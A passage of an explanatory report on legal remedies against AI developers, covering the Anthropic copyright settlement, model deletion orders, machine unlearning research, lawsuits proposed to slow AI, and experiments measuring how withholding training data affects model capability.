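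Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the copyright class action, or about $3,100 per work before legal fees and costs. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) rounds this to $3,000 and notes that it is four times the statutory minimum. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case after Judge Alsup retired, signed the order on 20 July 2026. By April, owners had claimed 91.3 per cent of the works. Other owners opted out, and some of them are suing Anthropic separately, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

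The judge cut the lawyers' fees from the $187.5 million they had requested to about $101.56 million, which leaves more for the owners. Anthropic is paying in four instalments that end in September 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website in the autumn, the first payments to owners were expected to go out by 15 November 2026.

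Anthropic must also destroy the files it downloaded from the pirate collections LibGen and PiLiMi, and any copies made from them, unless the law requires it to keep them, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement*. In return, the owners gave up their claims over Anthropic's copying of the listed books before 25 August 2025, including copying for training. They kept any claims over what Claude writes and later conduct. Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), an announcement by one of the authors' law firms, states that Anthropic did not get a licence for future training.

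The Anthropic settlement did not require the company to destroy any model. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) describes the payment as compensation for training Claude on pirated copies, but Anthropic states that no part of either collection of pirated books was in the training data of any model it released commercially. One author asked the judge to order Anthropic to delete its models. The judge refused, saying that such requests went beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it.

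Several authors objected that the payment was too low. At $150,000 per work, the listed books could have brought $72 billion. The judge thought these authors had underestimated the risks of a trial. The class might have lost, and even if it had won, an appeals court might have found a multibillion-dollar award so large that it violated Anthropic's right to due process.

### A ban or a price

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguish two ways of protecting an entitlement. A property rule forbids anyone to take it without the owner's consent, while a liability rule lets someone take it and pay a price that a court sets. An author who wants to keep a book out of every model therefore needs a property rule.

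For Anthropic, the settlement worked more like a price. In August 2025, shortly before the settlement, the company's revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year, so $1.5 billion was a serious expense. But in early September it announced $13 billion of new investment, and by February 2026 its revenue was running at $14 billion a year. At that rate, it would take in $1.5 billion in about 39 days.

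Meta reported that training the largest version of Llama 3.1 took 30.84 million hours of processor time, which would cost about $62 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement could have paid for 24 such runs. But in November 2025 Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, twenty times the settlement. The payment may have displaced some research, but it didn't stop the company from building larger models.

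Piracy still cost Anthropic 150 times as much as buying the books would have. At $20 for each second-hand copy, all 482,460 books would have cost less than $10 million. No company that expects to be caught would choose to pay that much more, so damages on this scale can discourage pirate downloads without keeping the books out of training.

Most training would stop if developers had to pay that price for all their text. At $3,000 for each 100,000 words, a collection the size of K2-Horizon's 22 trillion tokens would cost about $500 billion. Developers will not have to pay this under the present statute, because most owners of web text never registered it. Copyright liability is therefore very large for registered books and newspaper archives but very small for most other text.

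A lawsuit can stop a smaller company before any court awards damages. Ross, for example, closed its platform because of the cost of litigation. A start-up facing a claim for a few thousand registered books might be unable to raise money or find a buyer, even if it would probably have won. The developers of the most capable models can therefore pay damages and continue under the same rule that forces smaller competitors to stop.

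Liability also does less to restrain developers because damages come years after the conduct. Anthropic downloaded the pirated books in 2021 and 2022 and began paying in 2025. A successful developer can cover the damages from what it has earned in the meantime. Paying $8.1 billion would take more than half of the roughly $13 billion OpenAI reportedly took in during 2025, but it would not make any model less capable.

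An owner who wants something closer to a property rule has to ask for an injunction, which American judges don't grant automatically. Since the Supreme Court's 2006 decision in *eBay v. MercExchange*, a patent case whose test courts also apply to copyright, the owner must show that it faces irreparable harm and that money would be inadequate. The judge also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest.

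Evidence that publishers sell training licences helps them argue against fair use but weakens their case for an injunction, because it suggests that money would compensate them. An author who refuses to license at any price has a stronger case for an injunction but a weaker argument about lost fees.

### Orders to destroy a model

American copyright law also lets a judge order the destruction of infringing copies and of the things used to make them. In its original complaint in December 2023, The New York Times asked for the destruction of all OpenAI and Microsoft models and training sets that contained its work. To grant this, a judge would have to find that a model holds copies of the newspaper's articles or is a means of reproducing them, and then decide that destruction is appropriate. The judge could instead choose a narrower remedy, such as a filter. In Germany, the Munich court ordered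 OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine songs' lyrics in its models and its answers, but did not require it to destroy the models.

A model deletion order, also called algorithmic disgorgement, requires a company to destroy a model it built from data it obtained or used unlawfully. The aim is to stop the company from keeping the benefit of its violation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, developed the remedy in cases about deception, children's privacy and unfair surveillance.

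| Company | Year | Conduct | What it had to destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy | 2019 | collected Facebook data through a personality quiz that misled users | the data and any algorithms or equations derived from them |
| Everalbum, a photo storage app | 2021 | used customers' photos to develop face recognition, and kept photos after promising to delete them | the photos and face data at issue, and the models developed from users' photos |
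| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo | 2022 | collected young children's data through a diet app without parental consent | the data and any models or algorithms developed from them |
| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | 2023 | used face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves | the images and any models or algorithms developed from them |

WW also paid $1.5 million, a thousandth of Anthropic's settlement. Rite Aid agreed not to use face recognition for surveillance for five years. Cambridge Analytica had already filed for bankruptcy and did not contest the case, while the other three companies settled. The orders therefore show terms a company may accept, but not whether a court would uphold them if a company contested them.

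The models in these cases each did one job, and none was a leading general-purpose model. Most of the companies could carry on without them. Each company also had a direct relationship with the people whose data it misused, so the agency could point to a broken promise or a missing consent. A developer that crawls public websites has usually made no promises to their authors. If unlawful data made up 0.1 per cent of a training set, destroying the model would also destroy what it had learned lawfully from the rest, and end a service that millions of people might use.

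The remedy has continued to spread in narrow cases. In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator ordered Alipay, a Chinese payments company, to destroy a model that scored customers on how likely they were to have enough money for their purchases. Alipay had built the model with data from users of Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service, who had not agreed to the transfer. In the United States, the government used its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to tell the FTC to review past orders that might burden AI innovation. That December, the agency set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service accused of making fake reviews easy to produce. Rytr's case did not involve model deletion, but an agency that withdraws a mild order is unlikely to seek the destruction of a frontier model on similar grounds.

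Tiffany Li warns in *Algorithmic Destruction* (2022) that ordering companies to delete models may hurt small companies more than large ones. A start-up may have only one model, while a large developer can retrain or switch to another. This limits the remedy's value as a general way to slow AI, though a deletion order against a frontier developer would still reduce its current capabilities more than almost any fine.

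### Privacy regulators and contract claims

European data protection authorities can fine a company or order it to delete a model without the company's agreement. The maximum fine for a developer with €50 billion in turnover would be €2 billion. Individuals can also sue for compensation, but each has to prove that the breach caused them harm, which may be only anxiety about a record they cannot find.

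These powers are weak against a company with nothing in Europe to seize. Authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, a face recognition company, a total of €90.5 million between 2022 and 2024 and ordered it to delete Europeans' photographs or stop using them. Clearview replied that it was not subject to European law, and it kept operating. Regulators have mostly preferred to negotiate with companies that have European offices and customers, as Ireland did with X and Meta.

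In a contract case, a court normally awards enough money to put the claimant where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. A website may struggle to prove that a crawler caused any loss beyond some server time, and American courts do not usually award punitive damages for breach of contract. Some sites set the damages in advance. Under X's terms, anyone who views posts without permission owes $15,000 for every million viewed in a day, which comes to $15 million for a billion posts. A court may refuse to enforce such a clause if the sum bears no reasonable relation to the likely loss.

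The parties can agree on stronger remedies. When hiQ ended its dispute with LinkedIn, it accepted the $500,000 judgment and an order to destroy software and algorithms built from the scraped profiles. A publisher could write a similar duty into a licence, requiring a developer that broke the terms to withdraw its model. A frontier developer would probably refuse, because it could then lose its main product in a dispute over a single archive.

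### Removing one source from a finished model

If destroying the model is too drastic, a court might order the developer to remove only the unlawful material. This is difficult, as it is with erasure requests under privacy law, because the parameters mix the influence of every document. The adjustments made for each document also depend on the documents that came before, so subtracting the adjustments made for one book would not give the same model as training without it.

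Exact retraining solves this by starting again without the book. It guarantees that the new model learned nothing from that copy, but it costs as much as the original run, and the developer has to repeat the post-training and testing. The method in *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule and colleagues, 2019) reduces the cost by dividing the data into separate parts, training a small model on each and combining their answers. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model that used it. In tests on simple classification tasks, this was up to 4.6 times faster than full retraining. A large language model built this way would lose too much ability, because each of the smaller models would learn from only a fraction of the data.

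*FlexOlmo* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, tries a similar approach with language models. Each data owner trains a separate module alongside a shared public model, and the developer can later switch that module off. The combined model scored 41 per cent better on average than the public model alone. Removal works only for data the developer kept separate from the start, so the method suits a licensed archive better than a web crawl. It also shows that a developer could build a model from which a court could order a source removed.

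Approximate unlearning instead changes the finished model, usually by briefly training it to predict the unwanted text less well while preserving its other abilities. *MUSE* (2024) tested eight such methods on news articles and the Harry Potter books. Most methods reduced word-for-word recall, but many also damaged the model's general ability, and they handled repeated removal requests poorly. With all but one method, an outsider could still tell from the model's behaviour that it had been trained on the text.

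Unlearning often leaves the information in the model. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger made models unlearn a set of facts, then fine-tuned them on some of those facts and tested them on the others. This recovered 88 per cent of the models' original accuracy, although the facts used for fine-tuning did not reveal the ones tested. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that storing the parameters less precisely, a common way to make a model cheaper to run, could undo unlearning. Models retained 21 per cent of the unwanted knowledge before this compression and 83 per cent after it.

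More thorough removal takes more computation. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Bruce Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that suppresses an ability in one model, then trains a new model, starting from random or partly randomised parameters, to imitate it. The ability was about as hard to restore in the new model as in one retrained on filtered data, and the method took 60 to 80 per cent of the computation needed for retraining. This is a useful saving, but the developer would still have to pay for most of a training run. It would be cheaper to leave the book out of the next model's training data, since large developers train new models regularly. A court could order this with little disruption, though the existing model would stay in use in the meantime.

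An output filter is cheap and can work immediately, but it often blocks too little or too much. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that stopped every exact match with the training data. Users could still get the text by asking for it with small changes, such as in capital letters. In late 2024, ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer", so it could not discuss anyone with that name. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

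Which method is good enough depends on the purpose of the law. A filter may satisfy a songwriter who wants ChatGPT to stop printing lyrics, or a person whose address a chatbot reveals. Neither a filter nor most forms of approximate unlearning would satisfy an author who objects to the developer benefiting from their book at all. A regulator may want to remove an ability that depends on facts about viruses. Even exact retraining without one textbook would leave most of that knowledge in place, because the model may have learned the same facts from hundreds of other sources.

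### Models that anyone can download

All these remedies work only if the developer controls the model. If the developer has published the parameters, anyone who downloaded them has a complete copy that runs without the developer's servers. The developer cannot find these copies, change them or switch them off. Users can also remove a filter, because it is separate from the parameters. They may also have fine-tuned or compressed the model into new versions with different names.

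Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023. Within about a week, someone had posted the parameters on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing them.

The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a closer example, because the problem was in its training data. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that LAION-5B, the collection of image links used to train the model, included links to child sexual abuse material. They recommended withdrawing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked added safeguards. LAION took the dataset offline and later published a version with 2,236 links removed. Runway, which had released the model, deleted its page on Hugging Face in August 2024 without giving a reason. Other users had already uploaded copies, which remained available.

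The EU's AI Act lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. For an open model, such an order could stop the developer from distributing it and might persuade large hosting sites to remove it. Cloud companies and hospitals would probably stop using it too, since they have reputations and assets to protect. But an order against the developer doesn't bind other people who already have copies, and a court would have to identify and pursue each of them separately. To keep an unlawfully trained open model out of circulation, a court has to act before the developer publishes it.

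## Whether withholding data slows capability

Courts have no reliable way to remove a textbook's influence from a finished model, so data law meant to limit what models can do has to keep the text from developers before training. Withholding the text slows AI only if models are noticeably worse without it and developers can't easily replace it.

### Lawsuits as a brake

Since at least 2022, some people who worry that AI could cause a catastrophe have proposed slowing its development with copyright suits. They reason that slower progress in capability would give safety research more time. Developers train on huge amounts of text and images that they have not licensed. If courts required licences, developers would have much less data, and their models would be less capable. Artists and writers often can't afford to sue, so donors could pay for their cases, as the investor Peter Thiel secretly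 paid for the lawsuit that bankrupted the news site Gawker.

By 2023, supporters had turned this into a broader strategy. They argued that courts could enforce existing laws at once, while a new statute might take years and AI companies would lobby to weaken it. They wanted to fund cases in Europe as well as the United States, and to add suits over personal data, working conditions and pollution. They were copying environmental groups that challenge one coal plant after another over any violation they can find. Some also liked licensing because it would pass part of AI's profits to the people whose work the models learned from.

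Critics who shared the goal of slowing AI thought such suits were poorly targeted. They argued that a company could fix the legal violation without reducing the danger, since a model trained on licensed books is no safer than one trained on pirated copies. Royalties might satisfy most creators without slowing any developer. Supporters answered that many creators want the power to refuse, and that creators can help slow AI whatever their motive, just as people who oppose a coal plant because it would spoil their view still help to delay it.

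Critics also warned that a weak case could set a precedent that helps every later defendant. Supporters agreed and called for careful preparation, especially in Europe, where earlier judgments generally have less binding force than in the United States. The risk proved real when the writers suing Meta lost, partly because they had barely argued market dilution, their best theory.

Others feared that people inside AI companies who take safety seriously would see such lawsuits as a bad-faith nuisance and withdraw their goodwill. Supporters replied that years of friendly relations had not stopped the companies from building larger models. A few critics objected to the indirectness and said that anyone who wants to ban a technology should campaign openly for a ban. This objection is weaker when the artist has a genuine claim, because a donor who funds the lawsuit does not have to share the artist's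 reasons.

Lawsuits are also slow. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 and was still waiting for a ruling on fair use almost three years later. A licensing rule would favour companies that can afford licences and countries that ignore them. By leaving models less text to imitate, it might also push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Some people expect systems trained mainly that way to be harder to control. Supporters of withholding data doubted that trial and error could soon replace text.

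Both sides mostly took it for granted that losing unlicensed data would make models much worse. Researchers have since tested this.

### The data compliance gap

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) measures the "data compliance gap", which is the difference in performance between a model trained on all available data and an otherwise identical model trained only on data whose owners have not opted out.

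Researchers at two Swiss universities started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages from Common Crawl. They removed every page from sites whose robots.txt files blocked major AI crawlers in January 2025, even if Common Crawl had fetched the page before the site opted out. This removed 8 per cent of the tokens. News, science and health sites lost the most pages.

The researchers then trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the full collection and another on the filtered collection, using 100 billion tokens for each. On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the first averaged 42.5 per cent and the second 42.8 per cent, so complying with the opt-outs did not measurably lower scores. To simulate a wider refusal, the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, which cut the tokens by about another 4 per cent. The model trained on the remaining data averaged 42.6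 per cent. Scores did not fall even on questions about politics and recently changed facts, where news should help most.

Material that one site withholds can remain in a training collection because other sites republish it. In the full collection, 0.354 per cent of documents shared a passage of 50 consecutive words with an article on the New York Times site. After filtering, 0.267 per cent still did, about three quarters of the original rate, because blogs and other sites had copied or quoted the newspaper.

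The compliant model did worse on facts that usually appear in tables and lists, and on questions containing deliberate falsehoods. To look for losses in particular subjects, Fan and colleagues trained a compliant model, already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, on 100 billion more, with or without pages from sites that had opted out. Adding nine medical sites, including WebMD and the journals of the American Medical Association, raised its score from 61.4 to 63.0 per cent on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical abstracts, and from 44.5 to 46.9 per cent on a second test that includes public health questions. Adding news or mathematics and science sites had no consistent effect.

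The medical result is suggestive but small. PubMedQA has only 1,000 questions with expert answers, so a gain of 1.6 points amounts to at most 16 questions, and a shorter version of the experiment found no gain on that test. The comparison between subjects was also uneven, because the medical sites held about 10 billion tokens and the news sites about 1 billion.

The main experiment also tested only one of the two ways opt-outs can hurt a model. It changed the content of the training data but not the amount. Both models were trained on 100 billion tokens from a pool of several trillion, so neither ran short of text. The results therefore do not show what happens when a developer wants to train on all the available text and opt-outs leave less of it.

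### Large models trained on permitted text

The same Swiss group applied the method to a much larger project. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. The group checked the robots.txt files of up to two million of the largest sites in its data and applied the January 2025 opt-outs to pages going back to 2013. This removed about 8 per cent of the English text and 4 per cent of the text in other languages.

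The larger Apertus model averaged 67.5 per cent on tests of general language understanding, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B averaged 67.3 per cent. But Apertus did much worse than Llama on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.

| MMLU score | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 61.6% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 63.4% | 75.9% |

These figures may mean that opt-outs hurt large models more than small ones, since large models can memorise more of their training data, but the comparison was not a controlled test. Apertus devotes about 40 per cent of its data to languages other than English, uses a training method that discourages memorisation, and differs from Llama in its design. OLMo 2, another model with openly published data, scored 71.9 per cent with only 32 billion parameters. The figures therefore don't establish that opt-outs explain the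 whole gap, or even most of it.

A licensing requirement would be much stricter than honouring opt-outs, which still lets a developer use any page whose owner has said nothing. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) approximated such a requirement by using only text that is in the public domain or that its owner has released under an open licence. They gathered eight terabytes from 30 sources, including open-access research papers, patents, court decisions, old books, Wikipedia, computer code and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. They left out anything written by a language model, because it is unclear who can license text from a model trained on unlicensed works.

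They used this collection to train two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The first beat older models of the same size and training budget, including Meta's first LLaMA, on more than half of the tests. It was particularly good at programming and academic questions but weaker on everyday common sense, such as how to carry out a household task, probably because few people openly license blogs about their hobbies.

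Comma still trailed Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model trained on 36 trillion tokens, on most tests. Comma's developers had already repeated some sources up to 16 times to reach two trillion tokens. A strict licensing rule would therefore have allowed models roughly as capable as those of 2023, but made it hard to reach the level of 2025 models in the same way. Much less openly licensed text is available in languages other than English. Gienapp and colleagues (2025) assembled 154 billion tokens of such text in German for *The German Commons*, less than half of one per cent of the amount used to train Qwen3.

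Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison of datasets in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, training models of the same design on 300 billion tokens from each. FineWeb-Edu does not screen pages by licence, while the other three datasets in the table aim to use permissively licensed text. The scores are for models with 1.7 billion parameters.

| Training data | All 11 tests | MMLU | Nine tests, without MMLU and CommonsenseQA |
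|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 57% | 26% | 64% |
| MixtureVitae | 56% | 39% | 59% |
| Comma | 50% | 27% | 56% |
| Common Corpus, English part | 47% | 25% | 53% |

Restricting training to open text lowered scores, relative to FineWeb-Edu, by seven to ten points with the two conventional open datasets but by only one point with MixtureVitae. *MixtureVitae* (2025) combined permissively licensed text with lower-risk material and added a large amount of synthetic mathematics, code, reasoning and instructions. The gap was this small almost entirely because of MMLU and CommonsenseQA, two tests on which familiarity with such question-and-answer material helps. On the other nine tests, MixtureVitae remained five points behind.

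MixtureVitae also shows how a licensing rule can leave a gap. Its synthetic text came from models with permissive licences, but a permissive licence on a model does not mean that its developer licensed the text used to train it. A new model trained on the synthetic text could therefore gain some of the value of withheld works without being trained on the original pages.

### Adding publishers' books and newspapers

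Researchers in Norway could test the value of copyrighted text directly because the National Library holds digital copies of almost every Norwegian book and most newspapers. The government wanted evidence for a scheme to pay authors, and rightsholders' organisations agreed to the experiment. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) compared two models with 7 billion parameters, one trained on 40 billion words without the publishers' books and newspapers and the other on 82 billion words with them. Both models were trained for the same number of steps and tested on 28 tasks.

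The model trained with the publishers' text scored 6.73 per cent higher than the model trained without it. The researchers also trained the second model further on parts of the publishers' collection.

| Publishers' text added | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Nonfiction books | +3.22% |
| Fiction | −1.40% |

These models received 10,000 more training steps than the one they started from, so some of the gain may come from extra training. Training on fiction lowered the overall score but made the model's writing more varied. Few of the tasks measured storytelling, so the lower score does not show that novels are worthless to a developer.

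The benefit nearly disappeared when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English, instead of from random parameters. Perhaps Mistral 7B already had most of the abilities that training on the Norwegian text would have added. Its original training data, which its developer did not fully disclose, may also have included similar copyrighted material. In that case, the Norwegian model would still depend on copyrighted works that someone else had copied.

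Teaching the models to follow about 5,000 written instructions also narrowed the gap. So the study is good evidence that publishers' archives help a model trained from scratch in a small language, but much weaker evidence that withholding them would stop a developer that can adapt a model from abroad.

*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, 2026) tested how leaving restrictively licensed articles out of fine-tuning affects the accuracy of a model with 4 billion parameters. The model is given a report of a clinical trial and classifies whether a treatment significantly raised an outcome, lowered it or did not change it. Of the 2,657 articles available for training, 1,431 had sufficiently permissive licences. Training on those alone reduced accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, from about 94 to 93 per cent. But the model was given the relevant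 article whenever it answered, and Li did not change its pretraining data.

### The arithmetic of losing 8 per cent

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how well a model will perform from its size and the amount of data it reads. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted one to more than 400 training runs:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

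The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as N grows, and the third shrinks as D grows. The researchers estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models were trained on 18 trillion tokens, and the largest has about 72 billion parameters. This makes the size term 0.083 and the data term 0.080, so the predicted loss is 1.852. If the developer loses 8 per cent of its tokens, D falls to 16.56 trillion. The data term is then multiplied by (1/0.92)^0.28, an increase of 2.4 per cent, and the predicted loss rises to 1.854. The average probability (a geometric mean) that the model gives the correct next token falls from 15.68 to 15.65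 per cent.

The developer could make up for this by building a slightly larger model. The last column shows how much larger the model would have to be to reach the original loss with the remaining data.

| Tokens lost | Tokens left | Predicted loss | Model size needed to compensate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 18 trillion | 1.852 | unchanged |
| 8% | 16.56 trillion | 1.854 | 1.07 times |
| 50% | 9 trillion | 1.870 | 2 times |
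| 90% | 1.8 trillion | 1.925 | about 440 times |

Making up for the loss of 8 per cent of the text would have a trivial cost, and a large developer could bear the expense of losing half. Losing 90 per cent would be a real obstacle, because making up for it would take a model 440 times as large, which nobody could afford. Opt-outs would therefore have to cover most of the text before the shortage itself did much to slow capability.

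Alibaba increased its training data from 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5 in September 2024 to 36 trillion for Qwen3 in April 2025. At that rate, it would replace an 8 per cent loss in less than a month.

The example may understate the loss. It treats the missing tokens as a random sample, but the sites that opt out tend to be better than average. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that robots.txt restrictions covered about 5 per cent of the tokens in C4, a widely used web dataset, but at least 28 per cent of those from its most important, actively maintained sources. It also found that terms of service restricted crawling for 45 per cent of C4. If courts treat such terms as valid opt-outs, as Advocate General Szpunar would in some cases, the loss could be closer to the third row of the table than to the second.

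The constants are also old, and Hoffmann and colleagues fitted them to runs of at most about 500 billion tokens, so the example applies the formula to 36 times as much data. Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the same experiments in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) and got different constants, which roughly halve the estimated effect of losing 8 per cent of the data. Neither version of the formula predicts how a small rise in average loss would affect a particular skill, such as diagnosing a rare disease.

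### Replacing withheld text

Repeating the text that remains is the cheapest substitute for withheld text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that training on a dataset up to four times was almost as good as training on the same amount of new text, but that further repetition helped less and less. If this holds for the largest models, a developer that lost 8 per cent of its tokens could repeat a small part of the rest, and one that lost half could train on the remainder twice. However, repetition can't supply a fact that appears only in the missing text, and it makes memorisation more likely, which increases the developer's exposure to claims like GEMA's.

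Better selection can also make up for having less data. Nezhurina and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on one trillion tokens from Nemotron-CC-HQ, a heavily filtered collection. It averaged 67 per cent on their tests, while SmolLM2, a model of the same size trained on 11 trillion tokens, averaged 66 per cent. The two models differ in other ways, so data quality may not explain the whole result. But the difference in tokens is far larger than the amount opt-outs have removed so far. Developers still need a large pool to select from, however, and Nemotron-CC-HQ itself comes from unlicensed web pages.

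Developers can also pay people to write new material. Specialist companies hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write example answers and grade the answers that AI models produce. In June 2025 Meta agreed to invest about $14.3 billion in one of these companies, Scale AI, though the deal also brought Scale's chief executive to Meta. A developer that commissions text can obtain the rights by contract, so no outside publisher can withhold it. Paid writing costs far too much to replace the trillions of tokens used in pre-training, but post-training needs much less text.

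Synthetic data are now the main substitute for missing text in pretraining, and supply nearly half of K2-Horizon's tokens. But much synthetic text is rewritten from web pages, so a developer that loses access to a page also loses the synthetic text it could have made from that page, unless it already holds a copy or finds the same facts on another site.

Shumailov and colleagues showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that models trained repeatedly on the outputs of earlier models lose rare words and facts and eventually produce nonsense when this synthetic text mostly replaces human text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that models did not collapse if developers kept the human text and added the synthetic text to it, which is closer to what companies do.

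Synthetic data has a more lasting weakness in factual knowledge. It made up 40 per cent of the training data for Microsoft's Phi-4, but the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin et al., 2024) states that models trained only on synthetic data did worse on tests of factual knowledge and invented more answers. A model can explain a known fact in many new ways, but it can't work out from other text what happened in a particular clinical trial.

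Post-training on automatically graded tasks depends least on other people's writing, because the model learns from its own successful attempts. Copyright owners, websites and people described in records cannot stop a developer from grading those attempts, for example by checking whether a program runs. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way without any human-written solutions, and the model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

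Such training still starts from a pretrained model. R1-Zero was built on DeepSeek-V3, which had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and it needed that knowledge to make useful attempts. Automatic grading also works only where a program can recognise a good answer, so it suits mathematics and code much better than history or bedside manner. This is a problem for those who want lawsuits to slow AI for the sake of safety. Many of them worry most about systems that can write software and carry out AI research, and developers depend least on publishers for that kind of work.

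### Forecasts that text would run out

Each lost source of text would matter more if developers were about to run out. In the first version of *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI predicted that developers would probably use up high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they revised the forecast, estimating the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and expecting the largest training sets to reach that size between 2026 and 2032.

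The first forecast was too pessimistic about the effects of a shortage, since models have continued to improve quickly through 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, about a ninth of the later estimate of the stock, and some of the tokens developers use don't come from human text. But the heavy use of synthetic data suggests that good text became scarce, even though text in general did not. Developers would have little reason to generate trillions of tokens if they could find equally useful pages for free.

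Token counts show that a developer can now train on many trillions of tokens without finding the same amount of new human writing, which early advocates of data lawsuits had little reason to expect. But the counts don't show how much of the recent progress came from synthetic text, graded tasks, better filtering or larger training runs, because developers usually change several of these at once.

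### What small models cannot show

Most of the controlled experiments used models with fewer than two billion parameters, because training two frontier models for comparison would be extremely expensive. Small models learn few facts, so withholding data can cost them only a few. Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about facts in New York Times articles. Their model trained on all data scored 28.9 per cent and the compliant model 27.5 per cent, where guessing would give 25 per cent. GPT-4o scored 89.8 per cent. A model with GPT-4o's score could lose far more than 1.4 points if its developer removed the sources of those facts, or almost nothing if the same facts appeared elsewhere in its training data.

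The ranking of datasets can also change with model size. MixtureVitae ranked eighth of nine for models with 130 million parameters but fourth for models with 1.7 billion. Nezhurina and colleagues also found that the differences between datasets generally grew as models got larger, so a gap near zero in small models may not stay there. Their largest model was far smaller than DeepSeek's or Meta's.

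The tests mostly consist of short questions with fixed answers, but developers now sell models that use software tools to do long tasks. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too small for a reliable test of scientific reasoning. Comparing two 70-billion-parameter models with the same design and languages, one trained with the opted-out pages and one without, would settle much more than another study of small models. Apertus comes closest to this size, but it has no matching version trained with the opted-out pages included.

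### Where withholding would matter most

The effect of withholding a source depends mainly on how many other sources contain the same information. Thousands of websites explain basic biology and report election results, so a single publisher's refusal changes little. But the results of an unusual drug trial may appear only in one paywalled journal article. This may be why Fan and colleagues found a consistent loss only in medicine.

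Withholding the unpublished medical and genetic records that privacy law protects most strongly would slow capability even more clearly, because neither training repeatedly on existing data nor using synthetic data can replace measurements of real patients. It could hold back specialised models for years, though it would also delay useful treatments.

Small languages are also vulnerable to withheld data, as the Norwegian study suggests, because a few publishers and broadcasters may hold most of the edited text. If they refuse to let developers use it, chatbots will probably be worse at writing Norwegian and answering questions about Norway.

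Licensing could affect image, music and film generators more than text generators, because a few large companies own big catalogues and a written description is a poor replacement for a recording. If courts enforced licences strictly, progress in song and video generators might slow noticeably. That would help musicians and film studios, but it would do little to reduce the risk from AI systems that can break into computers.

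Opt-outs remove text because its publisher objects, whatever the text is about. A developer that wanted a model not to know how a virus spreads would have to remove every passage on that subject, whether or not its owner had objected.

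## Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

Fan and colleagues removed 8 per cent of the text in a training collection because site owners had objected, and their model scored as well as before. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in their collection, but selected them by subject. Their models did no better than guessing on one test of that subject, while their other abilities hardly changed.

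### How a filter decides what to remove

A filter has to sort hundreds of millions of documents without using much computing power, so O'Brien and colleagues built theirs in two stages. They used a language model to list terms that suggest sensitive biology content, drawing on 24,453 documents on the subject that other researchers had collected. More than 90 per cent of the documents they filtered contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the training set without further checks.

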